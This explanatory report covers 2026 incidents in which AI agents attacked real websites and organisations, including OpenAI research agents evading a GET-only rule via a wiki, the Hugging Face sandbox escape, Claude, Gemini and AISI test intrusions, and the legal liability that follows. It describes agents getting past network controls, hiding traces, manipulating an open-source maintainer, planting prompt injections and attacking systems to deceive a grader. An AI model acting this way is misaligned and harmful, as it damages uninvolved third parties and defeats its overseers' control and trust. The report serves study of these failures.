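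OpenAI had not considered the case at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because the access "seemed consistent with public access". That is true of the file the agents obtained, but Transluce's records show that the agents had first tried to exploit the site. A disclosure rule based only on what an agent obtained will miss every failed attack.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The second point is not reassuring for other website owners, since it means an agent didn't need much skill to get in.

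### A wiki that accepted edits by GET

OpenAI had tried to stop its research agents from changing anything on the web. It let them send GET requests, which by convention only read data, and blocked the methods that write it. The agents got around this by finding a website that didn't follow the convention.

Four researchers documented the case at collusion.wiki in September. The agents were working on timed questions about statistics such as smoking rates in different states, usually in five rounds. They had about fifteen minutes for the first round and about a minute for later ones. Many agents received identical questions at different times, so an agent that was ahead could help those behind it if the agents had somewhere to leave messages.

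The agents began making test edits on public wikis on 11 May. On 24 May they reached DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Willison, who had written about the Google Web Accelerator dispute in 2005, identified the flaw in the wiki's software, which treats a value in the address exactly like one in a submitted form and so never checks whether an edit arrived by GET or POST. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* confirmed this from the source code.

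The agents left about 18,000 posts, with around 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They traded answers, tried to find out upcoming questions and shared ways to get past their restrictions. One agent posted a way around OpenAI's network controls, and four others reproduced it within twenty minutes. Some agents also attacked the wiki by probing for ways to run scripts in visitors' browsers and registering an account that imitated an administrator's. There is no evidence that the scripting attacks worked.

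A volunteer moderator had been fighting the spam since 2 June. At its peak, he was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. One agent noticed that he was working through the alphabet and named its backup page so that he would reach it last. Agent activity nearly stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared in the wiki's logs. The moderator spent five more weeks cleaning up. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after the researchers had published.

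The Google Web Accelerator deleted people's pages because it happened to follow the wrong links, whereas thousands of OpenAI's agents spent about two weeks looking for a place that would accept their writing. A safeguard that works on nearly every website offers little protection against agents that keep searching for one where it fails. The owner of a nearly abandoned wiki with 25-year-old habits was unlikely to fix such a weakness.

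### Fifty-five more sites

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, spent 48 hours at the end of September searching public data for similar traffic. It found signs of such traffic at 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the activity ran from March to 20 September and mostly involved public data. The 55 are websites that the agents targeted, and most show no sign of a break-in.

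Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents searched Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data website, for configuration files and a backup of the site's code that its owner might have left exposed. The researchers found no evidence that the agents got any of these files. Agents did reach test servers used by several organisations, including Data USA and the UN's trade and development body. Some of those servers returned data, all of it public as far as the researchers could tell. An unfinished version of a website is often less well protected than the public one, so an agent looking there for an ordinary file may easily come across something the owner never meant to publish.

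Agents also set up temporary mailboxes and tried to open accounts with the services they were using as go-betweens. An account at urlquery.net can keep its scans private, which can make it harder for a website owner to find out what happened. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the Financial Times the agents may have been covering their tracks. Her firm could not tell whether they meant to or were only working around the limits of a test.

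### How a lookup turns into a probe

In the earliest clear case, on 6 March, an agent was looking for figures on drug enforcement in Thailand. It requested the data directly and failed. It then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and when that failed too, it wrote a small program and got an outside service to run it. None of these steps attacked the Thai website, but by late May, agents that met the same kind of obstacle were testing websites for flaws.

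The obstacle was sometimes a real refusal, as with the Australian institute's firewall, but at Data USA it was the agents' own mistake. In the wiki case, some questions required figures from a dashboard that accepts only POST requests. OpenAI had forbidden those requests, so the agents had no permitted way to get the figures from the dashboard. An agent may not be able to tell these situations apart, because a typing error, an outage and a deliberate block can all appear as a short error message.

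The agents' next actions also varied in seriousness. Outlook India distinguishes between reading public information, using an exposed credential and trying to exploit a weakness. OpenAI's models accessed public data on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites without using any of the agency's credentials. At the Census Bureau, they used a developer's key they had found online to access public data. Only some agents tried exploits, and even in those cases most requests were ordinary. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests (1.4%) carried an attack, and at the Department of Education the known share was far smaller.

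### Training, set-up or weak websites

One explanation is that training taught the agents to behave this way. If a training run rewards correct answers regardless of how an agent got them, workarounds that produce answers will become more common. Cable and colleagues report that agents that may have been related were using urlquery.net for simple lookups in November 2025, getting around access limits by March, and trying exploits by May. The researchers say this progression is consistent with learning over one or more training runs but does not prove it.

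They have good reasons to be cautious. The November agents may have been different, and OpenAI may have changed its models or set harder questions in the meantime. The researchers at collusion.wiki could not tell whether the wiki agents were in training at all. Almost none of the known exploits worked, so agents can rarely have earned a reward for one, although go-betweens and shared answers often worked. If training was the cause, it seems more likely that it rewarded persistence and resourcefulness in general, and that attacks were a by-product.

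Another explanation is that OpenAI set up the runs carelessly. It gave thousands of agents access to the live internet, relied on a rule about methods that some websites don't follow, and took weeks to notice what the agents were doing. The Asymmetric findings also suggest that limits on web access may have pushed the agents towards more elaborate workarounds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI's runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). OpenAI has since cut these research environments off from the live internet and gives the agents stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and called in staff. If so, the set-up was a large part of the problem, and the company could have fixed it beforehand.

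The third possibility, that the websites were to blame, does not explain every attack. The agents also attacked websites that withstood them, and they had no way of knowing beforehand which ones would. Some websites did have weak security. The Medicare portal ran instructions from strangers, the wiki accepted edits by GET, and the Victorian key was publicly exposed.

Weak websites explain why some attempts succeeded, and the careless set-up explains how the requests got out, but neither explains why an agent looking for school statistics tried an injection. Training that rewarded such attempts is the most likely explanation, although a model that has read a lot about hacking might try one without ever having been rewarded for it. OpenAI's records of the models' reasoning and rewards could settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

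### What public traces leave out

Public records can show that agents attacked websites but not how often, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents attempted. Anthropic did supply such a total for its security tests. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and told Martin that it expected the review to take months. If the company publishes the number of runs it examined as well as the number of incidents, others could calculate a rate.

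The known cases are also not independent. The attack on the Department of Education, the Medicare intrusion and the probing of the Australian institute all happened between 17 and 21 June, when activity on the wiki was at its peak. The agents' heavy use of urlquery.net dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. Most of the incidents may therefore come from a few large runs, and counting websites would make the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

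Other gaps make it look rarer. Transluce and Asymmetric could see only requests that passed through services with public records. An agent that contacted a website directly would appear only in that website's own logs, and scans from a private account would not appear in public at all. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, partly by searching for the odd names and phrases that the wiki agents used. Such searches will miss any agent that writes differently or doesn't write at all.

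These cases are also weak evidence about the agents that people buy. The collusion.wiki researchers concluded that the wiki agents were running inside OpenAI, since the agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, at a cost that few outsiders would pay. They also thought that the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products would probably have blocked at least one of the exploits. Such safeguards may well stop a recognisable attack, but they are less likely to detect 200,000 ordinary-looking requests, or an agent that finds a key on a public page and uses it as the owner would. Transluce found similar traffic of unknown origin as late as 16 September.

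### What an operator should look for

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, distinguishes an agent that an attacker exploits from an agent that becomes the threat itself. Most defences against hijacking address only the first. A filter for instructions planted in web pages would have caught none of the attacks by OpenAI's agents in these cases, because the agents' instructions came from OpenAI and were harmless.

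The wiki agents took advice from text on an outside website, so a very strict filter might have flagged some of their messages. But other agents on the same kind of task had written that text, and it helped its readers do what they were already trying to do. A filter that checks whether a page diverts the agent from its task would have let it through.

The travel company could face the same problem during an ordinary task. A customer asks for the price of a room, and the hotel's booking page returns an error. A well-behaved agent reports that it couldn't find the price. Another agent tries odd values in the page's address, looks for a test version of the website or uses a key left in the page's code. The page contains nothing suspicious and the customer has asked for nothing improper, so the company can tell the two agents apart only by the requests they send after the error.

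## Security tests that reached real organisations

An agent in a security test is told to break into a computer, so an attack is expected, but the tester has to make sure it attacks the right one. In 2026, testers failed to do this in tests of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, mostly in environments run by the testing company Irregular. A similar failure occurred at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and OpenAI's agents escaped one of the company's internal tests and broke into Hugging Face.

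The Hugging Face case was the only one in which the agents had to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever a program does. In the others, the testers had left an internet connection available, by mistake or on purpose. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) rightly treats acting out of scope and escaping a sandbox as different problems.

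### Three intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic's first three incidents all came from capture-the-flag exercises at Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden data. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

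In the most damaging incident, the invented target shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually noted in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

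During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 harmed a real company that was not its target. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, intended for the machines of the test's invented company. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

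Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that had certified its secure connections, and it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses it, so a correct date can look wrong. When real scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. It had also gone to great lengths to open an account on the registry, including several failed attempts to get money for a phone number. Anthropic considers that this effort fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed about where it was.

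The third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* says that in one of the three cases the model chose not to pursue an attack, but by Anthropic's account this model had already broken in when it stopped.

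Checking whether the test machines could reach an outside address before the tests began would have prevented all three incidents. Comparing the invented company's name with real domain names would have helped only with the Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic also thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That is plausible for the two runs in which the model argued that the real company must be part of the exercise, since a list of targets would have contradicted that argument.

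### The same open connection at OpenAI, Google and Meta

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a mistake in its test environment affected several developers at once.

OpenAI (2026) describes a case very similar to the Opus 4.7 incident. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, and the name of an invented target matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's data. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model ever recognised the site as real.

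In May, Google's Gemini model got into the protected systems of three companies, according to *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Once again, an invented organisation shared its name with a real one. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details exposed in public repositories in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it realised that it had reached a real company. If so, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, but the only source for this is Google, which has not said which version of Gemini was involved.

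Google at first kept the incidents private because it had found no damage, and it compared them to a bug bounty. In a bug bounty, the owner of a system invites researchers to look for flaws and report them, but nothing published suggests that these three companies had given such an invitation.

TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* (2026) attributes the hacks to a bug in the test environment, so Gemini went through a connection that was already open, although the headline says that the agents "broke containment". The article quotes Irregular as calling the bug the "same issue" that had already come to light.

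Less is known about Meta's case than about the others. Meta has said that its models breached another organisation during testing by Irregular, but has given little detail. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all pointed to a misconfiguration, and that Irregular denied any "sandbox escape". The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (August 2026) reports that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper asked, so the list may still be incomplete.

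### An internet connection left open on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also had the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but included no rules for using the internet. AISI had thought that safety-trained models would not need such rules.

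It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent harmful files to real people and attempted indirect prompt injection by planting instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them.

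iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the model mistook two software developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets because of chance matches in keywords and network names.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

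Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models had been equally prone to such actions and the runs independent, there would have been a less than 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub for others to use, and later agents used them. Even the GPT-5.6 Sol run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Mythos 5 did more in this test, but the figures are a poor guide to how the models would compare if each had worked alone.

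The task may also have led agents to act outside the permitted scope. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within that scope. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and using them here would have stopped much of this activity. GitHub would have been harder to control, because it is an obvious place to download tools. Allowing access to GitHub would have let the agent post there too, unless the controls also restricted what it could send.

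### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to exploit one specified vulnerability in a program. The company launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no direct internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the usual filters. These agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report.

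They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used these and flaws in the site's own systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and to take full control of at least one production machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first command on one worker to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

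The agents also affected third parties other than Hugging Face. They stored stolen credentials and attack code in an account belonging to a customer of another, unnamed service. They took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and relayed traffic through it.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined what the agents did and why. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

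Many agents had started looking for another way because their task was impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. If they are right, models have passed some tasks that had no legitimate solution.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting that data, because OpenAI had never set up a check on how they got their answers. But the agents expected a grader to read the record of each run and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find a way to deceive that grader.

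OpenAI's report and the outside review differ somewhat on this motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues analysed 100 agents that joined at the peak and classed about 60% as mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. The categories overlap, but keeping answers off the internet would still have removed only part of the reason for the attack.

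Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. One agent refused, calling the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulating a real person. In the records the reviewers searched, no agent tried to warn a human.

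The three researchers had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do most of the reading. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their finding that agents knew they were out of scope comes from searches of between 10 and 30 records, though the quotations are hard to interpret any other way.

OpenAI had taken more precautions than Irregular or AISI, since its sandboxes blocked direct internet access. But agents could still reach a shared service connected to the internet, and no independent barrier stopped them when that service failed. Agents had already taken control of the same service in June by exploiting a different flaw. Removing the tasks that nobody could solve would have taken away much of the pressure on agents to look for a way out of the sandbox.

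### The causes side by side

The entries below compare six causes. "Unsolvable task" includes targets that an agent couldn't reach, and "silent prompt" means the instructions left out a relevant limit. "Exploited flaw" refers only to a flaw used to get out of the test environment.

| Case | Wrong belief about the network | Name collision | Unsolvable task | Silent prompt | Deliberate open access | Exploited flaw |
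|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Target hard to reach | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Not reported | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes | No | Target out of reach | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | No | No |
| Google at Irregular | Probably | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | No | No |
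| Meta at Irregular | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No | No |
| AISI | No | Chance matches misled an agent | Seemed so in some runs | On internet use | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | No | Yes, for many agents | No | No | Yes |

No cause appears in every case, but in four of the five cases with detailed accounts, the agent was stuck in at least some runs. The agents that attacked statistics websites in May and June had also usually met an error or a refusal first. Testers can remove a common trigger by confirming beforehand that the target is running and the task has a solution, which takes much less work than rebuilding a network.

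Clear instructions help, but the Hugging Face case shows that they are not enough. In ExploitGym, each agent's prompt limited it to the specified vulnerability and included a warning that any other approach would fail. Hundreds of agents recognised the limit and spent days trying to get around it. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests to measure how often a model attacked out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product, the rate was less than 1% of the rate with the plainer prompts used in research. Because the instructions and software changed together, the tests don't show how much the instructions alone reduced the rate.

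### Failures of set-up or of the models' values

Anthropic initially judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model, and alignment is how far a model acts as its developers intend. The testers had given the models false information, and the models had pursued only their assigned task, through a connection that nobody had closed. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned either.

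The similarity of the cases at Irregular supports this view. Models from three developers attacked real organisations that shared a name with an invented one, though nobody has said whether it was the same name each time. When separately trained models make the same mistake in the same environment, the environment may well be the cause. But the developers may also have trained their models in similar ways, by rewarding persistence.

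A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames poor operational security but adds two failures in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Mythos 5's argument about the date fits the description of motivated reasoning well. The Opus 4.7 runs are harder still to blame on the set-up, because the model continued after it had identified the company as real in its reasoning.

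It is still uncertain how much the models understood. In August, Anthropic was rerunning the episodes with specific details changed and examining the models' internal activity. The reruns could do much to settle the question. If a model stops once Anthropic removes the false statement that there is no internet access from the prompt, that statement was probably the main cause. If the model carries on, it is more at fault itself.

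Anthropic also noted that only the newest of its three models stopped. This is encouraging, but the company acknowledged that it is weak evidence. Each model faced a different exercise, and a cloud account unrelated to the test may have been a much clearer sign of a real target than anything Mythos 5 saw.

AISI takes a position between the two. It accepts that its own choices contributed to the behaviour, but it had not asked for deception and was surprised by how far the agent went. It can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent edited its posts after being challenged, which looks like an attempt to hide wrongdoing, but an agent that thought it was playing an attacker in an exercise might do the same.

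The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence of a fault in the models, because no false belief about the network explains it. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. It also found a source in training, where in one case an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Probing of out-of-bounds systems became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. These findings make the same explanation more likely for the agents that attacked public websites.

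In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated third parties. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The comparison shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. It doesn't show that it did so in the real incidents, because Anthropic deliberately selected flawed environments and another language model simulated the results of every action.

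Both explanations are partly right. The set-up explains how the requests reached outsiders, and a sealed network would have protected every organisation harmed through Irregular, whatever the models' values. But the set-up does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on, or why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of scope. The public accounts of the Google and Meta cases, and of OpenAI's at Irregular, contain too little detail to judge.

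A tester can usually disconnect the internet, but an ordinary agent, such as the travel company's, is useless without it. Anyone who runs such an agent therefore depends more than a tester does on how the model behaves when it is stuck.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a general rate

Anthropic counted six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted 10 in 122, or 8%, a rate almost 2,000 times as high. Neither figure measures how often agents attack third parties in general, and most of the gap may come from what each organisation counted and in which tests.

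Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts. AISI's total might be zero under Anthropic's standard. Anthropic's total would probably be higher under AISI's standard, because it would also include runs in which a model scanned outside systems but failed to get in.

The 141,006 runs also covered very different situations. Claude could have obtained internet access in all of them, but Anthropic has not said how many involved a target that was hard to reach, an invented name that belonged to a real company, or a task that led a model to look outside the test environment. Four of the six intrusions came from a single exercise, and the rate for that exercise can't be worked out from the published figures. It would be 40% if Irregular ran the exercise ten times and 0.04%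 if it ran it ten thousand times.

The six runs amount to three incidents, each with its own model and exercise, so they were not six independent events. If one company name had been chosen differently, there might have been only two incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth, which shows that the first review did not capture everything.

The rate for agents in public use could be lower or higher. Commercial products have filters that Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents, and few users ask an agent to break into anything. But commercial agents often have open internet access from the start, whereas most of Anthropic's tests were meant to have none. The rate can also change sharply with circumstances. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack, but nearly all of those already established on the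 message board did.

A more useful figure for operators would be how often an agent attacks someone else's system when its task is blocked and it can reach that system. To calculate this rate, a developer would have to count all the runs in which both conditions held, including those in which the agent gave up. None of the disclosures includes that count.

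## What the law says and who answers for the requests

Computer-crime laws punish people and companies, not AI agents. When an agent breaks into a website, a court has to find a person who did what the law forbids with the required state of mind. An outsider who plants instructions for the agent usually meets both requirements. An operator whose agent attacked a site unprompted may have started the agent without meaning to attack anyone, and no court has yet decided whether that is a crime.

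### The offences and their elements

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. It protects practically every computer connected to the internet. Britain has the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and Australia's offences are in Part 10.7 of its Criminal Code. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its member countries, including Portugal, to create offences in their own law. Article 2 lets them add conditions, such as that the intruder got past a security measure.

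| Provision | Forbidden conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information | Intends the access |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or a command that damages a computer without authorisation | Knows of the sending and intends the damage |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and so damaging it | Intends the access; (B) also requires recklessness about the damage, while (C) requires only damage and loss |
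| UK, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access to a program or data | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised |
| UK, section 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer or hinder access to it, or is reckless about doing so |
| Australia, 478.1 | Causing unauthorised access to restricted data, or changing it | Intends this and knows it is unauthorised |
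| Australia, 477.2 | Causing an unauthorised change to data | Knows the change is unauthorised and is reckless about impairing the data or access to it |
| Australia, 477.3 | Causing unauthorised impairment of communication to or from a computer | Knows the impairment is unauthorised |
| Budapest Convention, Article 2 | Accessing all or part of a computer system "without right" | Intends the access |

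The American statute's definition of damage includes making data or a system unavailable, so a flood of requests can qualify. The Australian code defines restricted data as data behind an access control system, which excludes ordinary public pages.

A failed attack can still be a crime. The British section 1 offence is complete once someone makes a computer do something in order to get in, even if the attempt fails. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had given money to a tsunami appeal and then feared that the site was fraudulent. He altered its address to see whether he could reach folders outside the public part. He got nothing, but the court fined him £400. OpenAI's agents did much the same at Data USA. The American access offence requires the intruder to obtain information, but attempting it is also a crime.

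A person can be liable for requests they did not type. Under the Australian code, people cause an intrusion if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and the British section 3 offence includes causing somebody else's act. Either rule could cover starting an agent. Proving the person's state of mind is harder, because both offences require the accused to know that there was no permission.

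### Permission on a website that anyone can open

The owner of a public website lets anyone read it without an agreement, and courts have had to work out the limits of that permission.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department's rules forbade the search, but his login was valid. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's guide to recent rulings, the test is whether someone enters files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their purpose. An agent's reason for reading a page will therefore matter much less than which part of the site it reached. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put an area off limits or whether the barrier must be technical.

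A year later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a case about hiQ Labs, an analytics company that copied public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. The court held, at a preliminary stage of the case, that collecting data open to everyone is not access "without authorization". It had been stricter about pages behind a login in its 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where users had shared their passwords with a company that then used their accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could still withdraw permission, so the company broke the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter.

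*Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first appeal over a shopping agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for the user. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and Perplexity had declined to label their requests in a way that would let Amazon block them. A district court ordered the agent off Amazon in March 2026.

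The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that an assistant is a tool. They concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Konnath's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned only the preliminary order, so Amazon can still argue its case in the district court.

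This ruling may not protect operators of other agents. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and their reasoning depended on how Comet is built. The travel company's page fetcher is built the opposite way, with the company's own server contacting the hotel's site. If the owner of the machine that sends the request is the one accessing the site, then the company accessed the hotel's site. If the company instead used a fetching tool that ran on the model developer's servers, the same reasoning would mean the developer accessed the site, even though the company gave the agent its task. No court has decided either case.

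The ruling may even weaken the legal position of a developer that runs its own agents. No customer was using a browser when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal. If the model is only a tool, then OpenAI probably accessed the portal itself and would have to defend itself on intent.

Permission to read a page also doesn't extend to everything a server can be made to do. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The English High Court held that a company with an email address consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt its system. For similar reasons, a website owner's consent doesn't cover a query that exploits a database to run unintended commands.

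The law is less clear about trying odd values in a web address. A US court convicted Andrew Auernheimer over a scheme that collected about 114,000 email addresses from AT&T by changing a number in a web address. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. It did not settle whether it is a crime to take data that a server sends to anyone who guesses the right address.

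Albanese said the Medicare portal's blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An Australian prosecutor would still have to show that an access control system protected the files. Guest access without a password would weaken that argument for files guests were meant to open, but it would do little to excuse running commands on the server.

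OpenAI said that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (quoted in Edison, 2026, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*). This statement is relevant to what the company intended, but not to legal authorisation, which only the portal's owner could give.

### The travel company's agent in three versions

In the first hypothetical case, a planted hotel review makes the agent exploit a flaw in a rival hotel's website and copy its guest list. In the second, the agent gets around a booking page's error, without any planted text, by using a key left in the page's code. In the third, the company hires a tester whose agent is supposed to attack a copy of the booking system, but the agent breaks into the systems of an unrelated business with a similar name.

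| Party | Hijacked agent | Agent escalates on its own | Agent mistakes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector | Very likely guilty | None | None |
| User | Not guilty of an innocent question | Not guilty of an innocent question | The client intended a lawful test |
| Operator | No intent, unless it learned of the attack and let it continue | Undecided; knowledge is the main obstacle | Intended an attack but believed it had permission |
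| Model's developer | No intent | No intent, unless it also ran the agent | No intent, unless it also ran the test |

The law applies most clearly to the injector, though finding them is difficult in practice. Someone who writes instructions so that a machine will break into a website has made a computer act in order to gain access, and knows that the owner has not agreed. British law does not require the intent to be aimed at a particular computer, so it is no defence that the injector could not know which agent would read the review. The injector may also have committed an offence against the travel company by misusing its agent.

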